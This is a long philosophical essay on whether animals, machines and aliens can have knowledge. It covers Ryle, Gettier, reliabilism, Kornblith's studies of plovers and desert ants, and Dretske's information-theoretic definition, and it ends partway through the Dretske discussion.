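# Whether knowledge applies beyond humans: animals, machines, aliens and other possible minds

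## What it means to know something, and what is being asked about other minds

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that asks what it takes to know something. According to Hannon, in *Knowledge, Concept of*, "know" is among the ten most common verbs in English, and linguists count it among the very few words that seem to have an equivalent in every human language. People also say that a dog knows its owner, an ant knows the way home, and a chatbot knows that Paris is the capital of France. Whether a dog, an ant or a chatbot can know something in the sense that a person does depends on what knowing is, and philosophers have not agreed on that even for people.

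### Knowing that and knowing how

The English verb "know" covers several relations. A person can know Vancouver or her neighbour by being acquainted with them, know that Turin is in Italy, and know how to swim. Knowing that something is the case is called propositional knowledge, because what is known is a proposition, which can be true or false. Many sentences without the word "that" also report propositional knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a person who knows whether the shop is open, or who won the election, knows the proposition that answers the question. The sentence about the chatbot is therefore about propositional knowledge. The one about the dog may be about acquaintance only, and the ant's knowledge of the way home might be a skill.

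Ryle (1945) made the classic case for separating skill from propositional knowledge in *Knowing How and Knowing That*. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but he still plays stupidly because he cannot see which maxim fits the position or how to act on it. Learning further truths about how to apply the maxims would not help him, since he would then need to know how to apply those, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing truths, however many, is not enough for knowing how to do something.

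His opponents, the intellectualists, hold that it does. On the version that Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended in 2001, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. In a counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil that this is a way the pupil could swim too. The pupil believes it but would still drown if thrown into the pool. Intellectualists answer that the pupil has the right proposition but does not grasp it in a practical way. Their critics find the notion of grasping a proposition practically obscure, or suspect that it presupposes know-how. The dispute is unresolved, so a good performance by an animal or machine does not by itself show that it knows any facts.

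Ryle also argued that knowing a fact takes some know-how. Suppose a man once worked out the distance from Oxford to Henley and can still recite it in a list. If he cannot use the figure to work out how far Oxford is from a village near Henley, or to criticise someone else's wrong estimate, Ryle thought we would say that he no longer knows it. He called this the difference between the "museum-possession" and the "workshop-possession" of knowledge. A device that stores sentences and returns them on request may not pass this test. Ryle also did not think that performing well always shows skill. A trainer can drill a circus seal to do complicated tricks, but the seal, unlike a recruit learning to shoot, does not become a judge of its own performance.

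### Truth, belief and justification

For propositional knowledge there is a standard starting point, the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. On this analysis a person knows a proposition when three conditions hold together, and only then:

1. the proposition is true,
2. the person believes it, and
3. the person has justification for that belief.

The truth condition is the least controversial. Nobody can know that eighty-four is a prime number, because it is not one. Philosophers call knowing factive, meaning that a person can know something only if it is true. Believing is not factive, since people can believe falsehoods. Everyday speech is looser, and when a team that is far behind wins in the last seconds, spectators may say they "knew" it would lose. Allan Hazlett has argued from such talk that the English verb "know" is not factive, though even he accepts that the state of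 knowing requires truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*. Most epistemologists treat the spectators' remark as exaggeration. Truth in this sense does not depend on whether anyone can check it. If a coin lands heads and no one ever looks, it is still true that it landed heads.

Belief here means outright belief, which is closer to having settled a question than to thinking one answer likely. In 1966, Colin Radford gave an apparent counterexample to the seemingly obvious claim that knowing requires such belief. Albert takes a history quiz, is sure he does not know when Queen Elizabeth died, and correctly answers "1603". He gets most of the other questions right too, so he evidently once learned the dates and has retained them. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that he believes it tacitly, or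 that such a hesitant answer does not express knowledge.

Philosophers have not always treated belief as a condition of knowledge. In *Justified True Belief*, Verhaegh (2025) examined nine English-language epistemology textbooks published between 1899 and 1959 and found that before the Second World War, textbook writers seldom tried to define knowledge, and many thought it was not a kind of belief. As the Oxford philosopher John Cook Wilson put it, "the man who knows does not believe at all what he knows". This history gives only limited support to the view that a machine could have knowledge without beliefs. The philosophers who separated the two took knowing to be an act in which a mind directly apprehends its object, which is at least as demanding a requirement for a machine as having a belief.

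The requirement of justification excludes lucky guesses. If William is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, his belief was true but he did not know the coin would land tails. On the usual view among epistemologists, a person's belief is justified if her evidence in fact supports it, even if she has never argued for it. Nearly everyone is justified in believing that five and five make ten, for example, without ever having argued for it.

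### Gettier's counterexample

Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that the three conditions are not enough for knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that someone who validly deduces a conclusion from a justified belief is justified in believing the conclusion too.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, without realizing it. His conclusion is true, and he deduced it correctly from a belief for which he had strong evidence. Yet he does not know it, because his reasons are all about Jones's coins, while the coins that make it true are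 his own.

Cases like these, in which a justified belief is true by luck, are now named after Gettier, but philosophers described them much earlier. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described thirsty travellers who see a mirage, walk to the spot and find water there under a rock. Bertrand Russell gave the example of someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time. The same problem can arise without human reasoning. If a thermostat's sensor has jammed at twenty degrees and the room happens to be at twenty degrees, its reading is correct by the same sort of luck. Any definition of knowledge loose enough to include thermostats would have to deal with such cases.

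Philosophers first tried to fix the analysis by adding a fourth condition. One proposal was that the belief must not rest on a false step, as Smith's does. But suppose a man in a park sees a robot in a field that nobody could tell from a dog by sight, and a real dog is lying hidden a few feet away. His belief that there is a dog in the field is true and justified, and he seems to have inferred it from nothing false, but it still seems true only by luck. In 1994 Linda Zagzebski gave a general method for constructing such counterexamples, which works for any added condition that does not itself guarantee truth. She starts with a justified belief that meets the condition but is false. For example, Mary, whose eyesight is good, sees her husband's brother in the living room and takes him for her husband. Zagzebski then changes the story so that the belief is true by accident, because the husband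 is also in the room, out of Mary's sight. Mary meets every condition but does not know that her husband is in the room.

No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and some philosophers, including Williamson, think that knowledge cannot be broken down into simpler parts. So there is no agreed definition to test an ant or a chatbot against. Most epistemologists still accept that truth, belief and justification are each necessary for knowledge, and deny only that the three together are enough, so it is easier to argue that something does not know, by pointing to a condition it fails, than to show that it does.

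### Whether a knower must have access to its reasons

Whether animals and machines can know things depends most on how much a knower must be able to say or think about its own beliefs. Internalists about knowledge hold that a knower must meet some condition that depends wholly on its own perspective, typically that it has good enough reasons available when it reflects. Externalists deny this and hold that the right connection between a belief and the fact can be enough, even if the believer is unaware of that connection. The best-known form of externalism is reliabilism, the view that knowledge is true belief produced by a process that usually yields true beliefs.

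"Internal" here means discoverable by reflection. Epistemologists count the acidity of a person's blood as external, even though it is inside her body, because she cannot discover it that way. By the same standard, a number in a computer's memory is not an internal reason merely because it is in the computer.

Laurence BonJour gave internalism its best-known example in 1980. Norman is a clairvoyant who is completely reliable about certain subjects, but he has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has the power. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thought that Norman's belief plainly lacks justification and that externalists, who must credit him with knowledge, are therefore wrong. The example is effective because Norman has no more reason to trust this belief than he would a hunch.

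Externalists offer cases against internalism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* collects several of them. Chicken-sexers reliably sort male chicks from female ones without knowing how they do it, and some philosophers have concluded that they know which chicks are which. Small children learn a great deal from adults whose trustworthiness they cannot assess. Adults remember that broccoli is healthy long after they have forgotten where they read it. Internalists have answers to all of these cases, such as that the standard is lower for children or that the feeling of remembering is itself a reason. But each answer requires less access to one's reasons, and the less access knowledge requires, the weaker the case for denying it to animals.

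Externalism makes it easier for nonhumans to qualify as knowers. Mattey (2002), in *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*, remarks that small children and probably animals can possess information in the way externalists require, and that people are often tempted to say the same of computers. David Armstrong, who introduced the term "externalism", took a thermometer as his model. Laws of nature connect a good thermometer's reading with the temperature, and they may similarly connect a belief with the fact that makes it true. Armstrong used this model to explain what turns a true belief into knowledge, so his account still requires a believer. Standard externalist definitions also require belief, though they don't require reasons that the believer could find on reflection. To know where its nest lies, an ant would not need to defend its estimate, but it would need to have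 something that counts as a belief about the location.

Ernest Sosa's distinction between "animal knowledge" and "reflective knowledge" offers a way to reconcile externalists and internalists, since externalists can be read as describing animal knowledge and internalists as describing reflective knowledge. Mattey goes further and calls the debate sterile, because he thinks there is no such thing as knowledge without qualification for the two sides to disagree about. If he is right, the question "Does it know?" is incomplete until the kind of knowledge is specified.

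### Knowledge, the concept of knowledge, and information

Five cases will help keep the issues separate. The simplest is a thermostat, which switches the heating on when the room is cold. A desert ant wanders looking for food and then runs roughly straight back to its nest. A printed map shows where the roads go. A language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, answers questions about history and chemistry. The last case is an imagined alien that has a successful science of its own and perhaps no word that translates as "know".

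The map contains a great deal of accurate information, but hardly anyone would say that it knows the way to Oxford. Knowing seems to take more than containing facts, though it is harder to say what else it takes. The philosopher Keith Lehrer, whose theory Mattey explains, separates merely possessing information from knowing that the information is correct, and he wants to analyse the second. Yet he concedes that people also call mere possession knowledge, even when it results from a lucky guess. John Hawthorne has made a similar point with an example. Asked how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, a teacher may simply count those who answer "Vienna", without looking into their reasons. By this standard, the sentence about Paris could be true of a language model just because the model gives the right answer, though even the teacher presumably assumes that the students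 believe what they write.

Knowing something is different from having the concept of knowledge, which is the ability to think of someone as knowing and to distinguish that from guessing or being wrong. A toddler can know that there is milk in the fridge before she can think about who knows it. If the ant knows where its nest is, it need not have any thoughts about knowledge. The language model presents the reverse difficulty. It can write a competent essay on Gettier, which is some evidence about its command of the word "know" but leaves open whether it knows anything about the Battle of Hastings. This distinction is not quite neutral between theories of knowledge. A strict internalist, who requires a knower to see its own belief as well supported, is asking for something close to the concept, and will find the case for the ant's knowledge much weaker than an externalist does.

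### Three questions about other minds

The question "Can non-humans know things?" combines three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The most direct is whether animals, machines or aliens fit the ordinary concept of knowledge, the one people apply to each other. The debate over this question is about whether an ant has beliefs, whether a language model's answers are true by more than luck, and whether either needs reasons it can reflect on in order to know something.

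Another question is whether knowledge can be defined for a system without assuming that it has beliefs, perhaps by how its physical states vary with its surroundings. The thermostat and the map are the hard cases for this approach. A definition that includes both arguably describes information rather than knowledge, and one that excludes the map has to explain the difference in physical terms. Even a successful definition might define a new concept under the old name. That could be worth doing, but it would not show that the thermostat knows anything in the sense that its owner does.

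Another question is whether the best description of some systems would use the concept of knowledge at all. An observer might explain everything the alien does by citing its goals and its credences (degrees of confidence between 0 and 1), without needing to decide which of its opinions count as knowledge. A "yes" to one of these questions does not imply a "yes" to the others. A thermostat could meet some physical definition of knowledge, even though being told this would not help an engineer understand it. A biologist might find it hard to explain the ant's journey home without the word "know", even if philosophers decided that ants have no beliefs.

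## Knowledge as a natural phenomenon found in animals

Biologists who study animal behaviour often write that an animal knows where its nest is or which intruders to avoid. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Kornblith takes such sentences literally. He argues that knowledge, like water, is a natural kind, meaning a category that marks a real division in nature and supports scientific explanation. He draws on cognitive ethology, which studies the minds of animals, mostly in their natural surroundings. If he is right, many species besides humans have knowledge.

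### Studying knowledge and not the concept of it

Much of epistemology describes a case, such as Smith and the ten coins, and asks whether the person in it has knowledge. Kornblith thinks that philosophers who do this end up studying our concept of knowledge, when they should be studying knowledge itself. His model is a rock collector who gathers pieces of an interesting stone. She can pick out obvious samples before she can say what makes them one kind of stone. Then she examines them to find out what they have in common, and she may decide that some of her first samples don't belong. She is trying to discover a fact about the rocks, and her own idea of them may be wrong.

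Kornblith draws on a theory of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. On this theory, people could talk about gold long before they knew what gold was, because the word referred to whatever kind most of their samples belonged to. The word would have referred to that kind even if their most central beliefs about gold had been false. Kornblith thinks "knowledge" may work the same way. Descartes believed that knowledge required certainty, because he thought that nothing in the sciences could last without an absolute guarantee. The sciences have since succeeded without one, and very few people still share his intuition about knowledge.

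Thought experiments such as Norman the clairvoyant count for much less on this method. Geologists need not classify an imagined rock whose colour and hardness could never occur together, and Kornblith says a theory of knowledge likewise need not cover merely imaginable knowers. Intuitions are useful at the start, when investigators have no other way to pick out samples, but they lose weight as theory improves.

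Alvin Goldman, a leading reliabilist, doubted that knowledge is a natural kind and thought epistemologists should begin by describing our everyday notions, to learn what needs correcting. Kornblith answers that nobody expects chemists to begin with an account of folk chemistry. This answer works only if the word "knowledge" refers to something in nature. If the things people call knowledge turned out to have nothing important in common, Kornblith would conclude that there is no such thing as knowledge.

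The choice of samples is a more serious difficulty. Bermúdez (2006), in *Knowledge, Naturalism, and Cognitive Ethology*, points out that people can readily agree on samples of gold, whereas an externalist regards an internalist's clearest example of knowledge as marginal. Kornblith (2006), in *Reply to Bermudez and BonJour*, says that he tries to avoid controversial examples, and that internalists cannot account even for the cases they consider clear. That is a fair way to argue against internalism, but it does not make animals a neutral place to start, because a strict internalist would never have included a plover among the samples.

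### From information to belief, and from belief to knowledge

An animal has to find food, avoid predators and rear its young, so it needs internal states that carry information about its surroundings. Thermostats and printed maps also carry information, so this alone is not enough for belief. Kornblith credits animals with beliefs because biologists could not otherwise say what many of the animals' actions have in common. Ravens, for instance, will distract a hawk and steal its egg, and may move quite differently the next time they do it. In both thefts the birds want the egg and act on what they take the hawk to be doing, which a list of wing beats would miss. According to Kornblith, nobody has explained behaviour this complex without assuming that the animal represents its situation. He adds that beliefs are wholly physical, but that animals with the same belief need not share any one physical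 state.

Kornblith grants that belief is enough to explain a single act. A plover that believes a fox is coming will behave the same way whether there is a fox or only a shadow. He brings in knowledge to explain why plovers as a species can form beliefs about predators, and how this ability has helped them survive. Mostly false beliefs would not have helped, and luck could hardly have kept their beliefs true for generations. So the explanation must include a stable capacity, suited to the environment, that tends to produce true beliefs. Kornblith concludes that natural selection has favoured capacities for acquiring knowledge, and that knowledge is reliably produced true belief.

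This is a form of reliabilism, but Kornblith reaches it by starting from the capacities animals need to cope with their environment, rather than by asking what must be added to a true belief to turn it into knowledge. He calls knowledge an "ecological kind" because it is a matter of fit between an organism and its surroundings. Following the philosopher Richard Boyd, he takes natural kinds to be homeostatic clusters, groups of properties that stay together through external changes because they support one another. For knowledge, reliably produced true beliefs lead to behaviour that meets the animal's needs, which helps explain why the species keeps the traits that produce such beliefs.

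### Plovers that pretend to be injured

The piping plover nests on the ground. When a predator approaches, a parent may drag a wing as if it were broken and flutter off, drawing the predator after it. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau tested in the field whether the bird does this in order to lead the intruder away. In her experiments, people walked towards the eggs or chicks while observers recorded the direction of the bird's display, whether it watched the intruder, and what it did when the intruder changed course. The plovers nearly always displayed in a direction that would take a follower away from the nest. They watched the intruder, and if the person stopped following, they often came back and tried again.

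In another experiment, some people behaved threateningly near the nest and others walked past. The plovers learned to tell the two groups apart. Ristau also varied where the intruder was looking, and the birds reacted more strongly to someone who looked towards the nest. She concluded that the plover wants to lead the intruder away and, within limits, does what is needed to achieve this.

The basic movements of the plover's display seem to be largely innate, since a survey described in Audubon's *Injury or Illusion* found the display in 285 species from 52 families, including ducks, songbirds and owls. A sceptic can say that the plover is therefore only running through an inherited routine, but an animal can use innate movements to act on a belief, as people do when they run from a fire. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible*, argues that a single episode of behaviour can't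 be interpreted and that researchers need to study responses to whole classes of sensory input. Ristau's evidence meets that standard fairly well. When people came from different directions and did different things, the birds responded with different movements, all of which drew the person away from the nest. A few simple rules might produce the same results, and ordinary associative learning might explain how the birds came to recognise the dangerous people. But the more rules the sceptic has to add, the simpler it is by comparison to say that the bird has a belief about where the intruder is.

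The experiments are better evidence for belief than for knowledge. The "dangerous" people meant the birds no harm, so if a plover believed that they threatened her eggs, she was wrong. Ristau asked whether the birds act on purpose, not how often they are right about real predators. Kornblith's argument that they are usually right relies on the survival of the species. None of this requires the plover to think about what the intruder knows, an ability researchers have tested mainly in primates.

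### Ants that measure the way home

*Cataglyphis* ants search for food on the salt pans of North Africa, where there are few landmarks or none. According to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, single ants travel up to 1,200 metres on a trip and then return by a direct route. They do this by path integration, which means keeping a running total of the direction and length of every stretch they walk. They get the direction mainly from the sun and from the pattern of polarised light in the sky. If an ant has walked distances d₁, d₂, …, dₙ in directions u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, its route home is the vector

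h = −(d₁u₁ + d₂u₂ + … + dₙuₙ).

An ant that has gone 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, for example, has to walk 50 metres roughly south-west.

Displacement experiments show that the ant relies on this stored total. Researchers catch an ant at a feeder, carry it somewhere else and let it go. It sets off in the direction that would have taken it home from the feeder, walks about the right distance, then searches around the spot where the nest would have been.

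Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, tested how the ants measure distance. They trained ants to walk ten metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder and caught them there. They glued pig-bristle stilts to the legs of some ants and cut the legs of others down to stumps. Then they put each ant in a longer channel and noted where it stopped running straight and began to search back and forth. After the ants had returned to their nest and walked to the feeder again on their altered legs, the researchers retested them.

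| Legs | Where the ant searched if the legs changed at the feeder | Where it searched after walking both ways on the altered legs |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Unaltered | 10.20 m | (not applicable) |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Ants on stilts took longer strides and overshot the nest, while ants on stumps took shorter ones and stopped too soon. The error largely disappeared when an ant walked both ways on the same legs. This suggests that the ants have something like a step counter. *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes how they also measure distance by the apparent motion of the ground beneath them.

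It is harder to say whether the ant believes that its nest is ten metres away. Some of its behaviour looks very mechanical. When researchers caught ants at a feeder and put them down at the entrance to their nest, the ants ran away from the nest, in the direction that would have led home from the feeder. Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, made homing ants run away from home by having them repeat a familiar route to the nest after they had reached it. An animal with a belief about where its nest is ought to be able to correct that belief when it arrives there.

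Other experiments make the ant look less like a machine with a single function. Collett, Collett and Wehner's *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants* found that ants also use path integration to return to a place where they have found food. To do this, an ant must recall an earlier reading and compare it with the present one. It therefore uses the same kind of information for two goals. Ants also combine this information with smell. They cannot tell the smell of their own nest from that of another colony's, and Buehlmann, Hansson and Knaden's *Flexible weighing of olfactory and vector information in the desert ant Cataglyphis* found that they follow a nest odour only when path integration indicates that they are close to home.

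Ant researchers do not usually need to decide whether any of this amounts to belief. According to *The Meaning of Meaning in Insect Navigation Research* (Dhein 2021), they credit a process in the ant with content, meaning that it is about something such as distance, when the process reliably achieves a difficult goal. The evidence clearly justifies crediting ants with content in this sense, but philosophers disagree about how flexibly an animal must be able to use and correct a piece of information to count as believing it. Kornblith's definition of knowledge requires belief, so the ant is a borderline case, and the plover is a better candidate for a knower.

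If the ant has beliefs, reliabilism has sensible implications for them. The displaced ant has a false belief that came from a normally reliable process. One could also construct a Gettier case. If someone put an ant on stilts at the feeder and then released it fifteen metres from the nest instead of ten, it would stop roughly at its nest because the two errors would cancel out. Its estimate would be correct, but counting steps on unfamiliar legs is not a reliable way to measure distance, so the ant would not know that it was home.

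### Whether the explanation needs the word "knowledge"

Some critics accept the biology but deny that knowledge plays any part in it. The course handout *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* (2007) reconstructs Kornblith's reasoning as an inference to the best explanation: the best explanations of animal behaviour attribute knowledge rather than some other mental state, and they work only if knowledge is reliably produced true belief, so that is what knowledge is. The handout objects that if reliably produced true beliefs are what the explanation needs, a biologist can refer to them under that description and leave open whether they are knowledge. Roth, in a review of *Knowledge and its Place in Nature*, similarly argues that truth enters Kornblith's account by definition and not as a discovery by ethologists, and that saying the ravens know something does not help predict what they will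 do around an unguarded egg.

This objection is weaker than it seems. A chemist who explains why ice floats by talking about H₂O is explaining it in terms of water, even if she never uses the word "water". Likewise, if knowledge is reliably produced true belief, an explanation that mentions reliably produced true belief also mentions knowledge. Kornblith still needs to show that the ordinary word "knowledge" refers to this category, and the ethologists' explanations cannot show that by themselves. For this he relies on the comparison with the rock collector and on his arguments against rival accounts of human knowledge.

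Roth's stronger objection is that knowledge has nothing equivalent to water's molecular structure. Chemists can say what every sample of water shares and how this produces its familiar properties. A plover's eyesight and an ant's step counter may both be reliable, but for quite different reasons, and nobody has found a physical feature that distinguishes reliable processes in general from unreliable ones. Kornblith can reply that knowledge is a functional kind, defined by what its members do, and that belief doesn't correspond to a single physical kind either. This reply weakens the comparison with water, since different knowers may then share little more than being right most of the time.

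Selection also may not favour true beliefs as strongly as Kornblith needs. A small bird that takes every passing shadow for a hawk may outlive one that waits to be sure, even though most of its beliefs about hawks are false, because it loses only a few seconds by fleeing needlessly but could die if it missed a real hawk. This does not show that animals' beliefs are generally unreliable, since a bird that was equally wrong about where its food and nest were would soon starve or lose its young. But survival is evidence of reliability only about some subjects, and biologists have to check which ones.

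Kornblith's general answer to such doubts is to defer to successful science. Cognitive ethologists have explained patterns of behaviour that, he says, have no other available explanation, and he takes this as evidence that their terms refer to something real. That is a reasonable default for "belief", but it gives less support to "knowledge", because Kornblith concedes that belief is enough to explain any particular thing an animal does.

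### Whether human knowledge is the same kind of thing

Even if animals have reliable true beliefs, human knowledge might be of a different kind. Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge seems to allow for this. A person has animal knowledge when her beliefs respond directly to her surroundings, her past or her own experience, with little or no reflection. She has reflective knowledge when she also understands how a belief fits into a wider picture, including how she came to hold it. Kornblith thinks that animal knowledge is the basic case for humans too. He argues that species with different sense organs form beliefs in different ways, but nobody supposes that they therefore have different kinds of knowledge. In his view, reflection is likewise another way of reaching the same kind of knowledge.

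Kornblith also doubts that reflection is a very good means of reaching true beliefs. In one study he discusses, people compared several identical products and tended to prefer the ones on the right. When asked why, they said that the product they had chosen was better made. Thinking about their reasons left them with the same mistaken belief, held more confidently. BonJour replied that longer and more careful reflection would probably expose the mistake. Kornblith answers that the evidence suggests otherwise, since nothing in such a person's experience gives her a reason to reflect further. His evidence counts strongly against making reflection a condition of all knowledge, but it does not show that checking one's reasons never helps. A person can check them by looking inward, asking other people or running a test.

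Bermúdez is willing to grant that knowledge does not require reflection, but he disputes the assumption that unreflective human knowledge is the same as animal knowledge. He argues that human beliefs are connected by logic even when nobody is reflecting on them, and that logic depends on language. To think "A or B" is to understand that two thoughts cannot both be false, which requires the ability to think about thoughts and whether they are true. Bermúdez holds that a creature can think about a thought only through a sentence that expresses it. An animal without language therefore cannot think "A or B", or infer B from it when it learns that A is false. He thinks the same holds for thoughts such as "something is red", because to infer this from "that apple is red" a thinker has to take the thought apart and replace the part about the apple with a gap. Animals can still reason and correct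 their beliefs, as a rat does when pressing a lever stops bringing food, but on his view they do it without logic.

Kornblith replies that reasoning logically does not require thinking about logic. Young children say "or", and reason correctly from it, long before they have any notion of truth-values. He also recalls a medieval story about a dog that chases an animal to a fork in the path, sniffs one branch, finds no scent, and runs down the other without sniffing. The children are the better evidence, because they show that having a thought of the form "A or B" does not require a theory of truth. The dog story is an anecdote, and the dog might have run down the second path just because finding no scent on the first made the second more promising. Even if Bermúdez is right about logic, he has shown only that people with language arrive at some of their beliefs in ways that animals cannot.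 Whether this creates a different kind of knowledge depends on whether we classify knowledge by how it arises or by what it achieves, and Kornblith's remark about sense organs is a good reason to classify it by what it achieves.

In a review of *A Naturalistic Epistemology*, Kornblith's collected papers, Melis worries that a notion of knowledge broad enough to cover both humans and animals may leave out what is distinctive of human knowledge. To know something, a person has to believe it, and to believe it she needs the concepts involved, but it is unclear whether animals have concepts at all. Melis asks Kornblith to explain how human and animal knowledge are connected.

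### Other sciences, other kinds

Kornblith takes his samples of knowledge from ethology, but other sciences also use the word. The philosopher Martin Kusch asked why ethology should outrank the sociology of science, in which knowledge looks like a social kind. Edward Craig's rival account, on which the concept of knowledge serves to pick out good informants, also gives other people a central role. Stephens (2016), in *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind*, extends the objection to cognitive neuroscience, a field much closer to ethology. He argues that cognitive neuroscientists treat knowledge as long-term memory. One textbook he quotes gives knowing that Paris is the capital of France as an example of semantic memory, the store of general facts and concepts that a person can draw on without recalling where she learned them.

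Memory in this sense is not always true or reliable, so it does not fit Kornblith's definition. Stephens proposes keeping the idea that knowledge is a natural kind but dropping the claim that only ethology has a viable account of it. Ethologists ask why a species has an ability, and neuroscientists ask how the brain produces it. They may be studying the same phenomenon, with long-term memory as the structure underlying what ethologists call knowledge. Stephens notes that Kornblith himself once said that natural kinds overlap and that different sciences pick out related families of them.

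Pluralism is a sensible attitude to the sciences, but the example from neuroscience is weaker than it looks. A neuroscientist may count a patient's firm memory that Lyon is the capital of France as part of her "semantic knowledge", although it is false and so she doesn't know it in the ordinary sense. The neuroscientist seems to use the word for stored information, true or not. Kornblith can also reply, as he does about neuroscience in general, that it need not compete with ethology any more than physics competes with biology. Stephens's criticism does succeed against the claim that we can learn what knowledge is from ethology alone. A philosopher who wants the category that best explains successful behaviour has reason to look to ethology, but someone with a different question may need a different category.

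### Machines and aliens without an evolutionary past

Kornblith's account can easily include aliens that evolved on another planet. If coping with their surroundings led them to form true beliefs reliably, they would know things as plovers do. A machine built by engineers and an alien that came into existence by a freak accident are harder cases, because neither has ancestors. Kornblith's definition of knowledge does not mention ancestry, but his description of knowledge as a natural kind includes the role true beliefs play in natural selection.

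If an evolutionary history is essential to knowledge, nothing without one can know anything, however well it performs. But Kornblith's own argument counts against treating that history as essential. He holds that selection favoured certain capacities because they produced knowledge. The first animals with such a capacity must therefore have known things before selection favoured it. Evolution would then explain why knowledge is common among animals without being part of what knowledge is. The ant research also suggests this. Dhein argues that when researchers say what a process in the ant is about, they rely mainly on the goal it reliably achieves and less on its evolutionary history.

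On this reading, a machine with beliefs from a reliable process would have knowledge. Its material would not matter, since Kornblith does not think creatures with the same belief must be in the same physical state. But the support for extending his conclusion to machines is indirect. All his evidence comes from evolved animals, and as *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* points out, an argument from animal behaviour cannot show that every case of knowledge is reliably produced true belief.

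The main obstacle to crediting a machine with knowledge is that knowledge requires belief. A small robot could cross the desert, counting the turns of its wheels and reading a compass, and then drive straight back to its base. It would make the same mistake as the ant if someone fitted larger wheels halfway through the trip. If the ant's estimate of the way home is a belief, it is hard to see why the robot's is not. An engineer could explain everything the robot does from its circuit diagram, but on Kornblith's view this would not rule out beliefs, just as a complete neuroscience would not show that plovers have none. However, the robot's behaviour is too simple to give anyone a reason to credit it with beliefs. A machine that dealt with intruders as flexibly as a plover does would have a much better claim to having them.

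## Attempts to define knowledge as information in physical systems

On Kornblith's account, a machine has knowledge only if it has beliefs. Other accounts start with how a system's physical states vary with its surroundings. For example, the liquid in a thermometer rises when the room gets warmer, and would do so even if no minds existed. If someone could define knowledge in such terms, a scientist could in principle look for it in an ant, a computer or an alien organism without first deciding what it believes.

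### Belief caused by information

The best-known account of this kind is in Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), which summarises a book he had published two years before. Dretske, a philosopher, thought that cognitive scientists had things backwards when they treated information as something that minds read into the world. In his view information was there first, and minds developed out of it. He defined it using conditional probability, which is how likely one thing is given another:

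A signal r carries the information that s is F if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the needle's position guarantees that there is, and the driver could not have been certain of this from k alone. What a signal conveys can depend on k. A chess player who hears that a knight is not on one square learns exactly where it is if he already knows that it could only have moved to that square or one other.

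The probability has to come from a lawful connection. A thermometer carries no information about the room next door, even if both rooms happen to be at 22 degrees, because it would still read 22 if the other room were freezing.

Dretske gave several reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a coat is blue and the information that it is woollen without carrying the information that it is both, since each might be 0.91 likely and the combination less than 0.9 likely. Information should also survive copying. If a photocopy carries the information that a letter says something, and the letter carries the information that it rained in Turin, the photocopy should carry the information that it rained in Turin. With a threshold of 0.9, small errors would add up, and the information could be lost along a chain even if every link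 met the threshold. A lower threshold would also break the connection between information and knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know from this alone that the next ball drawn will be red.

Dretske defined knowledge as belief caused by information. Suppose a woman's friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three more times. If this pattern makes her believe that he has arrived, she knows it. If any knock would have convinced her, she does not know it, because the information was carried by the pattern, which did not cause her belief. Dretske applied this definition only to knowledge gained by perception. He wanted the definition to allow for knowledge in frogs, rats and dogs, so he did not require the knower to have reasons.

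The definition explains why Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's case. He reasoned from the false belief that Jones would get the job, and nobody can receive the information that something is true when it is false. His conclusion therefore did not come from information about the man who would get the job.

The obvious objection is that this condition is too strict. Gauges can stick and eyes can be deceived, so if knowledge requires a probability of 1, people know almost nothing. Dretske replied that engineers already treat a good voltmeter as a noiseless channel. They hold some background facts fixed, which he called channel conditions, such as the stiffness of the meter's spring, and consider how the needle varies with the voltage. It is logically possible for the spring to suddenly lose its stiffness, but engineers leave that possibility out of the calculation, much as someone who calls a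 fridge empty ignores the air inside.

The reply is a reasonable description of how people talk about instruments, but it makes information less objective than the definition implied. Dretske held that someone who sees Jimmy come home does not know that it is Jimmy if it could have been his twin, even if the twin seldom comes home that early. He also held that the owner of one ticket in a million cannot know before a fair draw that it will lose. Yet he excluded the possibility that a voltmeter's spring has failed, which may well happen more often than once in a million readings. So the size of the risk cannot explain why he treated the cases differently. Dretske conceded that the choice of channel conditions is partly pragmatic, and said the same of ordinary judgements about knowledge. If so, a physicist who had measured everything about the voltmeter would still have to decide which possibilities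 to ignore before she could say what information it carries.

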